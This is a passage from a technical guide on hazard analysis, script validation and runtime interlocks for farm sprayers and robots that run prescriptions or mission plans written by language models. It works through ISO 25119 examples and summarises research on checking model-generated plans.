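| Spray rate | Poisoning or burns, depending on the product | Pesticide in water, harm to wildlife | Scorched crop or surviving weeds |
| Seed rate | Almost none | Little, unless the seed has a pesticide coating | Wasted seed, lower yield |

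The main functional-safety standard for farm machinery, ISO 25119, covers only injuries that involve a malfunction of the electronic controls. Under its second part, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2019), the manufacturer need not treat a malfunction as safety-related if it can damage only property.

Some researchers find this too narrow. Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016) argue in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* that safety work should cover the robot's whole operation, since a robot can injure someone indirectly by hitting an object, and a crash can cause large material losses. The table supports them to some extent, since the worst result of a spraying error may well be a polluted stream, which no ISO 25119 rating would reflect. The Australian code treats environmental harm separately from workplace safety,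 requiring owners to follow the pesticide's label or permit and the rules that protect waterways and the Great Barrier Reef. A designer likewise needs a separate list of environmental hazards, with its own limits.

A further standard, ISO 10975, covers automatic steering guidance on machines with an operator on board. It excludes machines that need no onboard operator and does not specify how to ensure the integrity of the electronics (ISO, 2023).

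### How ISO 25119 turns a hazard into a requirement

The designer first defines the unit of observation, ISO's term for the system under analysis, its limits and its interfaces with other systems. The team then rates severity, exposure and controllability for each hazardous malfunction.

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injury, only property damage | Under 0.01% of operating time, or once in a lifetime | The operator or bystander avoids the harm easily |
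| 1 | Light or moderate injury, full recovery | 0.01% to 0.1%, or less than once a year | More than 99% of people avoid it |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | 0.1% to 1%, or more than once a year | More than 90% avoid it |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or severe disability | 1% to 10%, or more than once a month | People generally cannot avoid it |
| 4 | – | 10% or more, or almost every operation | – |

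Exposure means how often, or for how long, a person is where the failure could hurt them. If frequency and duration give different ratings, the higher one counts. Controllability covers only what people can do after the malfunction. A designer can't use the control system's ability to detect the fault and stop to justify a better rating, since the analysis is meant to determine how reliable that system has to be.

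Small machines go through the same process. Shutske gives the example of a robot weighing 100 pounds (45 kg), which would get a low severity rating if contact with it is harmless. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that weighs 1.9 tonnes loaded and travels at up to 3 m/s, enough to cause serious harm. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about 8.6 kJ, compared with about 83 kJ for a tractor and full trailed sprayer weighing 15 tonnes together and travelling at 12 km/h.

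A chart in the standard combines the three ratings into a required agricultural performance level (AgPL), from a (the least demanding) to e. The class below AgPL a, called QM for "quality measures", requires only ordinary quality management, such as ISO 9001. A severity of S0 ends the assessment. The 2010 edition also counted injuries that need only first aid as S0, but the current wording is "no injuries", so a designer should no longer rate bruises as S0.

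The manufacturer sets the level for each application unless a standard for the specific machine does so, according to the first part of the series, ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2018). Two manufacturers could therefore rate the same function differently. That part is still current, but ISO is reviewing a committee draft of its replacement, so a builder should check the edition before starting.

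If a function has several hazards, the highest level among them applies to the whole function. ISO (2018), in a draft of the second part, lists the four properties that determine whether a design reaches that level:

- the category, which describes the hardware architecture, such as one channel or two
- the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel
- the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects
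- the software requirement level, which governs how strictly the team must develop and test the code

Within limits, the designer can trade redundancy, component reliability and diagnostic coverage against each other, so a single channel made of very reliable parts can match two channels made of weaker ones. Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, also makes a large difference. If a speed controller fails dangerously once in 30 years of operation and detects 60% of such failures, an undetected one occurs about once in 75 years. With 90% coverage, the interval rises to 300 years. Two channels can still fail together, for instance if both speed sensors share a power supply, so the designer also has to look for common causes.

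### A request for more ground speed

In the previous section, a script rate that was too high for the pump caused a trailed sprayer to slow the tractor through TIM. A rate that is too low could make the tractor speed up. Suppose the nozzles need at least 48 L/min in total to form a proper spray, and the sprayer's software responds to low flow by requesting a higher speed. If the script sets a rate of 60 L/ha, the flow needed at 12 km/h is only 28.8 L/min, so the sprayer requests 20 km/h to raise it to 48 L/min.

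The request may be harmless on a straight pass, but the software should cancel it before the tractor turns at the end of the field. The malfunction to rate is that the software fails to cancel the request and the tractor accelerates from 12 to 20 km/h in the turn. All the figures and ratings that follow are assumed for this example.

Take a turn with a radius of 6 m and a sprayer whose wheels are 1.8 m apart and whose centre of gravity is 1.5 m above the ground. The sideways acceleration in a turn, as a fraction of gravity, is

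v² / (r × g)

which is 0.19 at 12 km/h and 0.52 at 20 km/h. Treated as a rigid body, the sprayer tips on level ground when this fraction exceeds half the wheel spacing divided by the height of the centre of gravity, or 0.6. On a side slope of 10% that falls towards the outside of the turn, the limit drops to

(0.6 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.47

At 20 km/h, the sprayer therefore stays upright on level ground but overturns on the slope, where the critical speed is about 19 km/h. Liquid moving in the tank would lower the critical speed further.

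**Severity: S3.** The sprayer could pull the tractor over with it, and a driver without a seat belt might not survive.

The exposure rating is E4. If the field is 400 m long, each pass takes 120 seconds at 12 km/h. With 20 seconds for each turn, the machine spends 14% of its time turning. On a hilly farm, almost every job will include some turns on a slope.

The **controllability** rating is C3. If the tractor gains 1 m/s every second, it reaches 19 km/h in just under two seconds. The driver would have to notice the surge and brake within that time. C2 requires that more than 90% of people can do this, so C3 is the cautious choice without a trial showing that they can. TIM normally ends the session when the driver brakes, but this is a feature of the control system and can't improve the rating.

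No combination rates worse than S3, E4 and C3, so the required level is the highest, AgPL e. Ingibergsson and colleagues reached a similar result for field robots using ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots that has its own performance levels. Their table lists speed control at e and the emergency stop at d.

They also note that the whole path of a safety function, from sensor input to control output, has to reach the same level. Taken literally, this would include the script, because the rate in the script led to the speed request. Developing a statistical model on a remote server to AgPL e would be very hard. It would be much easier to have the tractor reject any implement request above 15 km/h. At that speed, the sideways acceleration in the turn is 0.30, well below the limit of 0.47. The speed cap then has to meet AgPL e, because it prevents the overturn, and the sprayer can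 request any speed without tipping over.

Grain Producers Australia lists a lower speed and a smaller working area as ways to reduce the consequences of an accident. Another option is to exclude side slopes from the ODD. The sprayer in this example would then not overturn at 20 km/h, but the margin would be thin (0.52 against 0.6), and the slope limit would need reliable enforcement.

### A script that raises the spray rate

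In the next example, the faulty weed map raises the rate from 150 to 180 L/ha. We assume that the sprayer cannot control ground speed, the product is a low-toxicity herbicide, the driver sits in a closed cab and nobody else is nearby.

An extra 30 L/ha of this product injures nobody, so the severity is S0 and the assessment stops there. The function falls outside the AgPL scale, and ordinary quality management is enough. This holds even though the rate is wrong for the entire job, which is E4, the worst exposure rating, and the driver has no practical way of seeing a 20% excess, which suggests C3, the worst controllability rating.

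On a 20 ha field, the error makes the sprayer apply 600 litres too much. If 150 L/ha already delivers the highest dose that the label allows, every hectare receives too high a dose. These are serious faults in a sprayer, but ISO 25119 has no rating for them.

A more toxic product changes the analysis, but how depends on what the designer includes in the unit of observation. ISO 25119 excludes toxicity hazards unless a malfunction of a safety-related control system directly causes them. If the unit covers only the sprayer, a rate controller that delivers the 180 L/ha specified in the script has not malfunctioned, even if that rate is wrong. If the unit also includes the recommendation software, the same event is a malfunction. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate, and a wrong recommendation carried out correctly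 is close to this.

Suppose the field borders a footpath and the product irritates the eyes. A walker in the drift would receive about 20% more product than at the correct rate, but most of the danger comes from spraying beside the path at all. The designer should therefore rate the function that keeps the nozzles closed near people. Plausible ratings, assumed here for illustration, are S1 because the injury heals, E2 because the situation arises a few times a year, and C2 because most walkers can move away. The designer would look up this combination in the standard's chart and apply the result to the nozzle shut-off, but still not to the rate controller.

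The higher rate also means the operator has to handle the concentrate one more time, because spraying 80 ha from a 4,000-litre tank takes three fills at 150 L/ha but four at 180 L/ha. That risk belongs in an assessment of chemical handling, which someone reviewing a script could easily overlook.

### Is the recommender part of a safety function?

A company that sells recommendations may argue that its software is not part of any safety function because it sets only agronomic values. ISO 25119 gives this argument some support, since the standard applies to control systems on tractors and farm machines and the recommender runs on a server. In the spray-rate example, the wrong value was rated S0. Keeping such software outside the safety functions is also practical, because a team would struggle to apply strict safety-software rules to a model that changes with each season's data.

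However, 60 L/ha is also an agronomic value, and in the speed example it helped to overturn a sprayer. A value matters for safety if it can affect anything that could hurt a person, however indirectly. To check this, a designer can take the worst script that the machine would accept and ask whether running it could injure anyone within the ODD. The designer should use that script even if the model seems unlikely to produce it, because a corrupted file or a mistake in units could.

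The argument holds if nobody could get hurt, which is usually the case for seed rate. It also holds for spray rate if the machine has no link between rate and speed and the product would not injure anyone at the highest rate the pump can deliver. The company still has to deal with the environmental damage.

The argument fails when the setting itself creates the hazard. Working depth is an ordinary agronomic choice, but a script that sets it can drive a tine into a gas pipe. Anhydrous ammonia is a fertiliser that can burn the eyes and lungs, so releasing too much too close to the surface could injure someone directly. The argument also fails when a script computes a boundary or route for a driverless machine, because that determines where several tonnes of machinery will go.

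In these cases the designer can either limit the machine so that even the worst script is harmless, and build that limit to the required AgPL, or treat the recommender as part of the safety function. The limit is nearly always better, because engineers can test a fixed speed cap or a minimum distance from a mapped pipe far more thoroughly than a model, and the limit still works when the model changes.

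The answer for one machine may be wrong for another. A software company whose scripts run on many makes of sprayer may not know which of them adjust speed to suit the rate, and a sprayer may gain this feature in an update. ISO requires manufacturers to redo the hazard analysis when a later decision changes the scope of application. For a recommender, every new type of machine that can run its scripts should count as such a change.

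### Recorded accidents

News coverage includes no clear case of an injury or recall traced to an AI-generated script for a farm machine, although a regulator's files could contain one that never made the news. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because the accident report would probably describe an overturned sprayer and the as-applied record would show that the machine had followed its script exactly. Investigators would have to ask where the script came from to find out that AI was involved.

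Accidents with automated vehicles in other industries can suggest hazard scenarios. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* describes one from June 2021, based on a US regulator's record. A worker was attending to one automated guided vehicle when a second approached and hit him with its forks. On a farm, the equivalent would be a mechanic kneeling beside a stopped sprayer while another machine keeps working the field. Felske and colleagues include a minimum distance between machines in their wheat-harvest example, but a designer should also consider people on foot repairing them.

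With so few accidents to learn from, teams have to estimate many of the exposure and controllability ratings. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate risk from such estimates. The method starts with a hazard list and a risk matrix, then models the robot, its sensors and any people nearby as three state machines, which move between defined states with given probabilities. A program called PRISM calculates the risk. A designer can use this to compare, for example, a more expensive detection system with a better warning for bystanders. The result still depends on the probabilities the team enters, but other engineers can see and challenge them.

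## Checking a script before the machine accepts it

Limits built into a machine can stop even the worst script from injuring anyone, but the machine will still carry out many scripts that are wrong. These are easiest to stop before the job starts, when rejecting a file delays work by a few minutes. The nine checks described here run from simple to demanding, and later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, software can't compare a rate with a limit until it knows the unit.

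The server can run most of these checks before it sends a script. The cab computer should repeat them because it can read the attached implement's description directly, and because someone may load a script from a USB stick, bypassing the server.

### Format, machine and units

**File format.** Scripts commonly come as ISOXML, the job format of the ISOBUS standard, or as a shapefile, an older mapping format. An ISOXML job must follow a schema, which defines what a file may contain and where. A shapefile consists of at least three files, containing the shapes, an index and a table of values. Checking the format catches a truncated download, a missing rate or a word where a number should be, but it misses any mistake that is correctly formatted.

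A script can pass a schema check and still be wrong, as an experiment with a simulated robot in a maize field shows. In *Towards Human-Robot Interaction in Agriculture Using Large Language Models* (2025), Rathy, Brandal and Khaksar had an OpenAI model write plans as short commands such as "drive(2)" and "turn(90)", and checked them against a schema. When the prompt included worked examples of other shapes, the model drove a correct triangle in only one of five runs. It often turned 90° where a triangle needs 120°, and a schema would not reject that turn because it is a valid command. With a plain instruction and no examples, all five runs succeeded.

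**Machine identity.** An ISOXML job can specify the implement it is meant for. The cab computer can compare this with the NAME and description that the implement sends when it connects. The comparison catches a script for a 36 m boom on a 24 m sprayer, or a job for a different machine. It misses anything the implement doesn't report, such as worn nozzles or the wrong product in the tank. A shapefile has no standard place to identify a machine, so the operator has to confirm the match.

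**Units.** The table in a shapefile may hold a column of bare numbers under a heading such as "Rate", and the operator picks the unit from a list on the display. Suppose the column for our sprayer contains 150, meaning 150 L/ha, but the display is set to US gallons per acre. One US gallon per acre is 9.354 L/ha, so the target becomes

150 × 9.354 = 1,403 L/ha

and the flow needed at 12 km/h is

1,403 × 12 × 24 / 600 = 673 L/min

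If the pump can send at most 120 L/min to the boom (a figure assumed here), a simple limit stops the script.

Confusing US gallons with imperial gallons is more dangerous, because an imperial gallon is only 20% larger. A rate of 150 L/ha is 16.0 US gallons per acre. A display that reads 16.0 as imperial gallons will set 180 L/ha, which the pump can easily deliver. Pounds per acre and kilograms per hectare differ by only 12%.

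The best protection against unit errors is to store a unit with every rate and reject any file that lacks one. ISOXML fixes the unit for each type of data, so nobody has to choose it on the display, but the software that wrote the file may already have converted from the wrong unit. Ordinary code should do that conversion, even when a language model writes the script. *AgriWorld* (2026), a framework in which models analyse farm data by running code, starts from the observation that a model working only in text cannot check coordinate systems or correct subtle unit errors.

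### The field boundary

Every zone with a rate above zero should lie inside the field's stored boundary. This check catches a script for the wrong field, coordinates in the wrong order, and a mismatch between coordinate systems that shifts the whole map. It misses errors in the boundary itself, and it can't protect a pond or a well inside the field unless someone has mapped it.

An ISOXML job can also specify three treatments that are not shown on the map: a default, one for when the machine loses its satellite position, and one for when it leaves the field. A check that covers only the mapped zones will miss them. For a pesticide, the rate outside the field should be zero.

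### Limits on the rates

**Absolute limits.** At 12 km/h, a pump limit of 120 L/min allows at most 250 L/ha. The nozzles' minimum flow of 48 L/min, from the previous section, sets a lower limit of 100 L/ha. Any rate outside this range is a mistake or a job the sprayer can't do, except a rate of zero for a zone that should stay unsprayed. The check has to use the planned speed because the range changes with it. At 8 km/h, the range is 150 to 375 L/ha.

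The check should accept a rate only if it is zero or between 100 and 250 L/ha. A rule that only rejects rates above 250 would let a missing value ("not a number") through, because in most languages comparing such a value with anything gives "false". The check should also reject the file rather than change the rates. If it trimmed the 1,403 L/ha script to the pump's maximum, the sprayer would apply 250 L/ha, which is 67% too much and looks more plausible than the original error.

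Limits on individual settings miss bad combinations. *Context-Aware Adaptive Pesticide Spraying for Agricultural Robots under Changing Weather and Terrain* (Vu and Liu, 2026) describes a small tracked robot for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the speed and spray flow in a strip of woodland and a mango orchard. In the woodland, the average speed fell from 0.93 to 0.55 m/s as the wind rose from 2.3 to 3.5 m/s, while the flow stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 L/min. Each value is reasonable on its own, but going by these averages, the combination put 60–75% more liquid on each metre of row in the stronger wind, when drift is worst.

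Vu and Liu slowed the robot to keep it stable, and their test papers showed less over-wetting than with a fixed rate (26% of the surface covered, against 62%). But the rules against unsafe output were part of the model's instructions. A separate program that calculated the dose from both flow and speed would have flagged the higher dose.

**Change between adjoining zones.** A zone at 240 L/ha between neighbours at 140 and 150 is within the pump's range but is probably a typing error or a bad sensor reading. Comparing each zone with its neighbours catches such mistakes. Soil can also change sharply, so the check should flag a large step for the reviewer, who can then accept it. The check misses any error that affects the whole map equally, such as multiplying every rate by 1.2, which leaves the ratios between zones unchanged.

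**Product label limits.** A pesticide label sets a maximum amount of product per hectare, while the script gives the volume of diluted spray per hectare. The check therefore requires the name of the product in the tank and its concentration. Suppose the label allows 2 L of product per hectare and the operator has mixed 2 L into every 150 L of spray. At 180 L/ha, the sprayer would apply 2.4 L/ha of product, so the check would stop the script. With 1.5 L of product in every 150 L of spray, the same script would apply 1.8 L/ha and pass.

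The label check misses a wrong mixture that someone has entered as correct. It also misses a breach of the seasonal maximum unless the software adds up earlier applications from the as-applied records. The limits should come from the official product register, because a language model may give limits from an old label or one from another country.

### Past seasons and human approval

**Agreement with past seasons.** Comparing a script's application rate with the field's history can catch errors that are well within the machine's limits. If a field received 145, 150, 155, 150 and 148 L/ha of similar products in the last five years, 180 L/ha stands out. The check doesn't work in a new field, which has no history, and it will flag good recommendations as well as bad ones, since growers pay for a model partly to do something different from last year. The software should therefore require a reason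 before releasing a flagged script.

Comparing a script with past records also misses errors that recur every season. If the flow meter always reads low, the records will show 150 L/ha when the sprayer applied more, and the next script for 150 L/ha will match them.

**Human approval.** The person approving a script may know things that no file contains, such as a new beehive beside the hedge or a ditch dug last week. People are much worse at finding a wrong number among hundreds of zones. The approval screen should therefore show the lowest, highest and average rates, the total volume, the amount of product, the change from last season and any zones that earlier checks flagged. For example, a reviewer can question "3,600 litres, 600 more than last year" on a 20 ha field far more easily than a coloured map.

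Approval should apply to one exact file, so that any later change cancels it. A digital signature can enforce this. A reviewer will still miss an error that looks plausible, and one who has approved fifty good scripts may not look closely at the next.

### A 20% overdose that passes every range check

The table follows two faulty scripts through the nine checks. In both, the right rate is 150 L/ha.

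| Check | 1,403 L/ha, from a mix-up of units | 180 L/ha, from a faulty weed map |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Passes | Passes |
| Machine identity | Passes | Passes |
| Units | Stopped if the file states its unit | Passes |
| Field boundary | Passes | Passes |
| Absolute limits | Stopped: 673 L/min, against a limit of 120 | Passes: 86.4 L/min |
| Adjoining zones | Passes if the whole map is affected | Passes if the whole map is affected |
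| Product label | Stopped | Stopped only if the planned dose was above 83% of the maximum |
| Past seasons | Flagged | Flagged if the field's usual rate is steady |
| Human approval | Hard to miss | Noticed if the screen shows last year's rate |

The 180 L/ha script can pass all of the first seven checks because the number is not wrong in itself. Finding the error requires information from outside the script. Last year's record is the easiest source to use, but it can show only that the rate is unusual.

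To learn whether the rate is wrong, someone has to test the weed map. A scout could walk to ten places where the map shows dense weeds. If weeds are dense at only four of them, the map doesn't support the recommendation. A second calculation from separate data, such as drone images instead of the original satellite images, would also help. Rerunning the same model on the same map would not help, because it would give 180 L/ha again.

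If the 180 came from the confusion over gallons, the weed map would be correct and scouting would not reveal the error. To catch it, the operator would have to compare the rate and unit on the display with those in the original recommendation.

### Plans written by language models

Much of a prescription can be checked with arithmetic. Language models can also write missions, which are ordered lists of actions with conditions, such as driving to the northern trees, taking a reading and, if it is low, photographing the next tree. The check on a mission has to cover what the plan means.

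In *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan missions for a four-wheeled robot in a pistachio orchard. The model received a map of the trees and a list of the robot's possible actions, then wrote each plan in an XML format based on IEEE 1872.1, a standard for describing robot tasks. A validator checked the plan against the format's schema and sent any error back to the model, which never needed more than one correction.

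The final plans therefore all passed the format check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin then reviewed the plans' meaning by hand. They counted all five missions that needed no spatial reasoning as successes, but only one of the six that needed it. GPT-4o couldn't trace the four corners of the orchard. In its one spatial success, it was asked to sample as many trees as possible within 100 m of travel, but its plan covered only about 17 m.

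Ambiguous wording also caused problems. A request for "2 pictures of nearby trees" produced a plan to photograph one tree twice, until the researchers specified two different trees.

*One For All* (Zuzuárregui, Toslak and Carpin, 2025) added a robot arm and used a later version of GPT-4o. The model now also chose which robot should do each job, and it almost always chose correctly. Because it was sometimes wrong, anyone who gives a model that choice still needs the machine-identity check. Seven of the ten missions listed in the paper succeeded. One of the three that failed had succeeded in the earlier system, before the researchers changed the model version and the schema.

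### Checking a plan with temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a way of writing rules about the order of events. It adds terms such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Take the rule that a sprayer must keep its nozzles closed near a stream. Let *near* mean that the boom is within 10 m of the stream and *open* mean that at least one nozzle is open. The rule is then

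always (not near or not open)

and a single moment at which both are true breaks it.

A model checker is a program that tests such a rule against every sequence of events that a plan allows and reports the steps that lead to any violation. Suppose a spraying plan closes the nozzles before each pass along the stream. The plan also has a branch for refilling, which sends the machine to the yard when the tank is empty, returns it to the same place and opens the nozzles. If the tank runs dry beside the stream, this branch opens the nozzles there. A trial run with a full tank would never reach that branch, but a model checker would find the fault because it explores every branch.

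Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish* (2026), built this kind of check into their planner. It works as follows:

1. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writes the mission plan.
2. A second agent, running the same model, writes an LTL specification from the same request without access to the plan.
3. The system compares how many tasks each agent found, and nothing else.
4. A program called Spot generates examples of missions that would satisfy the specification. An arbiter, either a person or another model, judges whether they match the request. If not, the second agent tries again.
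5. The model checker SPIN tests the plan against the specification and returns any violation to the first agent.

In the experiments, the arbiter was OpenAI's GPT-5, and each mission allowed ten retries in total. The researchers ran 14 missions five times each in simulation, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. Precisely worded requests succeeded more often (24 of 25 attempts) than vaguer ones (19 of 25). All 20 attempts at missions from working farmers succeeded, but the researchers had selected requests that suited the robot, and none involved conditions. The arbiter or SPIN raised 16 conflicts, and the system resolved ten of them by itself.

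These figures don't show how often the system released a bad plan, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know. The results count those cases as failures along with any good plans that the system never released.

The specifications also use a restricted form of LTL that has no "always", because the arbiter needs examples of finite length. The stream rule still fits if the job has an end:

(not near or not open) until finished

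But the restriction makes it easier to specify what a robot should do than what it must never do. The published example is a sequence of actions and sensor readings, with no rule about where the robot may go.

One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The model had these dimensions, yet a row along either side would have taken the robot out of the field. The results list a mission with a 300-foot row, apparently the same one, as five successes out of five. Its actions were in the right order, which is what SPIN had checked. The boundary check described earlier would have stopped this plan with one comparison.

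### When the specification repeats the plan's mistake

If a model writes both the plan and the specification, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and SPIN will then confirm that they agree. Suppose, for illustration, that the first agent misreads one request in 20. If the second agent's errors are equally frequent and independent of the first's, both agents are wrong on one request in 400. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both are wrong on one in 40.

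Zuzuárregui and Carpin kept the two agents apart because sharing even trivial information biased the result, and they chose an arbiter from a different company. They acknowledge that the arbiter can be wrong, but the arrangement found some real errors. In one case, an ambiguous request for readings from two neighbouring trees led to a wrong specification, which the arbiter rejected and the second agent corrected.

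Keeping the agents apart stops one from copying the other, but both still read the same request. If a farmer overestimates the length of his field, the error reaches the plan, the specification and the arbiter. A human arbiter might not help, since the farmer who thought his field could fit a 300-foot row would probably have approved one.

The most convincing approach is to have people, rather than the model, write the safety rules that apply to every job, such as staying inside the surveyed boundary and keeping below the label's maximum. Ordinary code can then test these rules against measured data. Zuzuárregui and Carpin similarly call for constraints that cover every mission. A specification written by a model is still useful for requirements that change from job to job, because no fixed rule covers them.

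A model can help apply human-written rules to hazards that appear only in free text, such as an operator's note about soft ground. *CORNAV* (2026) tested this for robots on construction sites. The researchers gave hazardous zones a mild label but attached notes that described the danger accurately. The model compared the notes with written safety rules and handled all eight test cases correctly, four hazardous and four harmless, with the same decisions in all 64 calls. Eight cases are very few, and the method depends on someone having written an accurate note.

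### A model that manages a whole season

*AgriAgent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model control of a crop from sowing to harvest in the crop simulator DSSAT. Every simulated week, the model receives soil, weather and crop data and passages from a farming text, and returns commands for equipment such as irrigation, fertiliser and lighting systems. A program checks the syntax of the commands and whether they exceed set limits, such as 30 mm of irrigation or 200 kg/ha of nitrogen in one step. It trims any command above a limit and logs the event. Trimming this way would reduce the rate in our script from 1,403 L/ha to 250 L/ha.

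The researchers tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on five crops in 90 weather sequences, or 450 growing seasons. With the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, maize in normal weather yielded 6,558 kg/ha of dry matter, compared with 990 kg/ha for a crop that nobody watered or fertilised. This leaves open whether the model can do better than a farmer or an irrigation timer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than leaving the crop alone.

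Qiu and colleagues also measured how often the model made harmful decisions with and without a weather lookup tool. For sugar beet, the tool cut the rate of serious errors by 55%, from two of 31 decisions to one of 35, in a single simulated year.

The definitions of those errors may be more useful than the percentage. The errors include applying a lot of fertiliser in extreme heat or when more than 20 mm of rain falls, and irrigating heavily after plentiful rain. The researchers used these definitions to score decisions, but a designer could also use them to check a command before it takes effect.

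DSSAT can't simulate standing water or plants flattened by wind, so a strategy that works in it may fail in a wet or windy year. *AgriManager* (2026) puts DSSAT and two other crop simulators behind a common interface, which would let a developer check whether a model's success depends on one simulator. *AgriAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated system of the same name that calls software tools and doesn't control any machine.

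### How far the experiments are from a tractor

| Work | Model (year of release) | What carried out the output |
|---|---|---|
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2025 | GPT-4o (2024) | Small wheeled robot taking readings in an orchard |
| Zuzuárregui and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o (2024) | The same type of robot, and a robot arm |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 (2025) | Simulated robot |
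| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5 (2024) | Crop simulator |
| Vu and Liu, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Tracked robot with a 20-litre spray tank |

None of these systems sent a script to a Task Controller or controlled a full-size sprayer. Vu and Liu's robot comes closest, since it applied liquid outdoors, but its tank holds only 20 litres, compared with 4,000 for the example sprayer.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so current models probably fail less often. *As You Wish* repeats four spatial missions that GPT-4o failed in 2025. Three succeeded in all five attempts, and the fourth, which asks for samples from the north, centre and east of the orchard, succeeded in two. Part of the improvement may come from the added checks and retries.

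The newest result does involve a real tractor, although it concerns steering. Oksanen asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write the 253 numbers that define a small neural network for steering (*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, 2026). Each model could try 25 versions in a simulator. In November 2026, four of the resulting controllers and four conventional or trained ones took turns steering the tractor on a 2.8 km course at about 1 m/s. An operator sat in the cab and never had to intervene. The models' controllers strayed from the path by 20 to 28 cm on average, compared with 18.5 cm for a standard method.

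The results were much worse without the simulator. Claude Fable 5.1 made ten separate attempts to repair a network trained for a different tractor. All ten replies correctly identified the cause, a delay between the steering command and the wheels, but only two of the repairs worked. A reviewer who approved the repairs because the explanations were correct would have approved eight bad controllers. A standard stability calculation, which uses only the controller's numbers and a model of the tractor, ranked the ten controllers almost perfectly by how many test paths they failed.

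## Interlocks and safe states while the machine works

Even after a script passes every check in the yard, a valve can stick, a cable can work loose or a walker can step out of the crop while the machine is in the field. Safeguards then have to act within seconds, often before anyone notices the problem. Some safeguards are interlocks, which block or stop an action unless stated conditions hold. Every safeguard also needs a safe state to put the machine in, which is the condition with the least risk after that fault.

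Better testing can't replace these safeguards, because engineers test for the behaviour they anticipate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an open environment will also produce behaviour they didn't anticipate.

### Why the safeguards need their own data

If the server that writes the script also sends the sprayer its maximum rate, the unit mix-up that turned 150 L/ha into 1,403 would also raise the limit from 250 to 2,339 L/ha. The script would then pass. A limit stored in the sprayer's own controller would still be 250 L/ha and would stop the script.

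Running two copies of the same software and comparing their outputs doesn't catch design faults, because both copies have the same ones, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. *GURU* (2026) cites similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to build the second system differently. On a sprayer, different engineers could derive the limits from pump and nozzle data, without using the field model.

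Sensors can introduce a shared error too. The Task Controller and a boundary stop may both get their position from one satellite receiver. If the receiver is off by 5 m, both will be wrong by the same amount, so comparing them won't reveal the error. An obstacle detector would not share that error.

The power supply is another common point of failure. If a spring closes each valve and electricity holds it open, the valves shut when the power fails, even if no computer is working.

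### Limiting a value and how fast it changes

The simplest safeguard is a clamp on the command. Let s be the requested value, u_old the previous output, T the time between control cycles, R the largest permitted change per second, and L and H the lowest and highest permitted values. Then

u_new = clip(clip(s, u_old − R × T, u_old + R × T), L, H)

where clip(x, a, b) = min(max(x, a), b). This returns x if it lies between a and b, and otherwise whichever limit is nearer.

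In the hazard analysis, a low spray rate made the sprayer request a speed of 20 km/h. With a speed limit H of 15 km/h and a rate limit R of 0.5 km/h per second, the tractor would take six seconds to speed up from 12 to 15 km/h and would then stay at 15 km/h. Without the rate limit, a tractor that accelerates at 1 m/s² would reach 15 km/h in 0.8 seconds.

The tractor that Oksanen steered with neural networks had a clamp on its steering command. Whatever the network's output, the command could change by at most 15° per second, or 0.75° in each 50 ms cycle, and could not exceed 30° to either side. Going from straight ahead to the limit would therefore have taken at least two seconds.

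A fixed clamp may be safe at one speed and dangerous at another. Ignoring tyre slip, the sideways acceleration in a turn, as a fraction of gravity, is

v² × tan(steering angle) / (wheelbase × g)

Oksanen's tractor has a wheelbase of 2.42 m. With its wheels at 30°, its sideways acceleration is 0.02 g at the test speed of 1 m/s, and would be 0.27 g at 12 km/h and 0.75 g at 20 km/h. The last figure is above the 0.6 g at which the example sprayer overturns on level ground. To keep the tractor's sideways acceleration to 0.3 g at 20 km/h, the steering limit would have to fall to 13°. A machine that works at several speeds therefore needs a steering limit that depends on measured speed.

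Stop commands must bypass the limit on how fast the spray rate can change. If the limit were 10 L/ha per second, going from 150 L/ha to zero would take 15 seconds, and a sprayer moving at 12 km/h would travel 50 m in that time.

A clamped value is also a sign that something upstream is wrong. Clamping may be enough for ground speed, because the slower speed is safer. But a clamped pesticide rate can still be an overdose, so the controller should close the nozzles and alert the driver.

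### Watchdogs and plausibility checks

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a working program keeps resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and a separate circuit puts the machine into its safe state. The program should reset the timer at the end of each control cycle. If an unrelated routine resets it instead, the main program can hang without triggering the watchdog.

Between devices, a regular "alive" message does the same job. It should contain a counter that goes up with each message, so that the receiver can distinguish a new message from an old one that a faulty gateway keeps repeating.

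Plausibility checks compare a command with sensor measurements to detect a program that is running but wrong. For our sprayer, comparing the required flow of 72 L/min with the flow meter's reading would miss the fault described earlier, because the faulty meter shows 72 when the true flow is 80.

Finding that fault takes a different measurement. Flow through a nozzle rises with the square root of the pressure, so 80 L/min needs (80/72)², or 1.23 times, the pressure that 72 L/min needs. A pressure sensor would show the extra 23%. The tank gauge would show it too, though more slowly, since after ten minutes the tank would be 80 litres emptier than expected. (Worn nozzles can hide the error from the pressure sensor, because they pass more liquid at the same pressure. The tank gauge would still catch it.)

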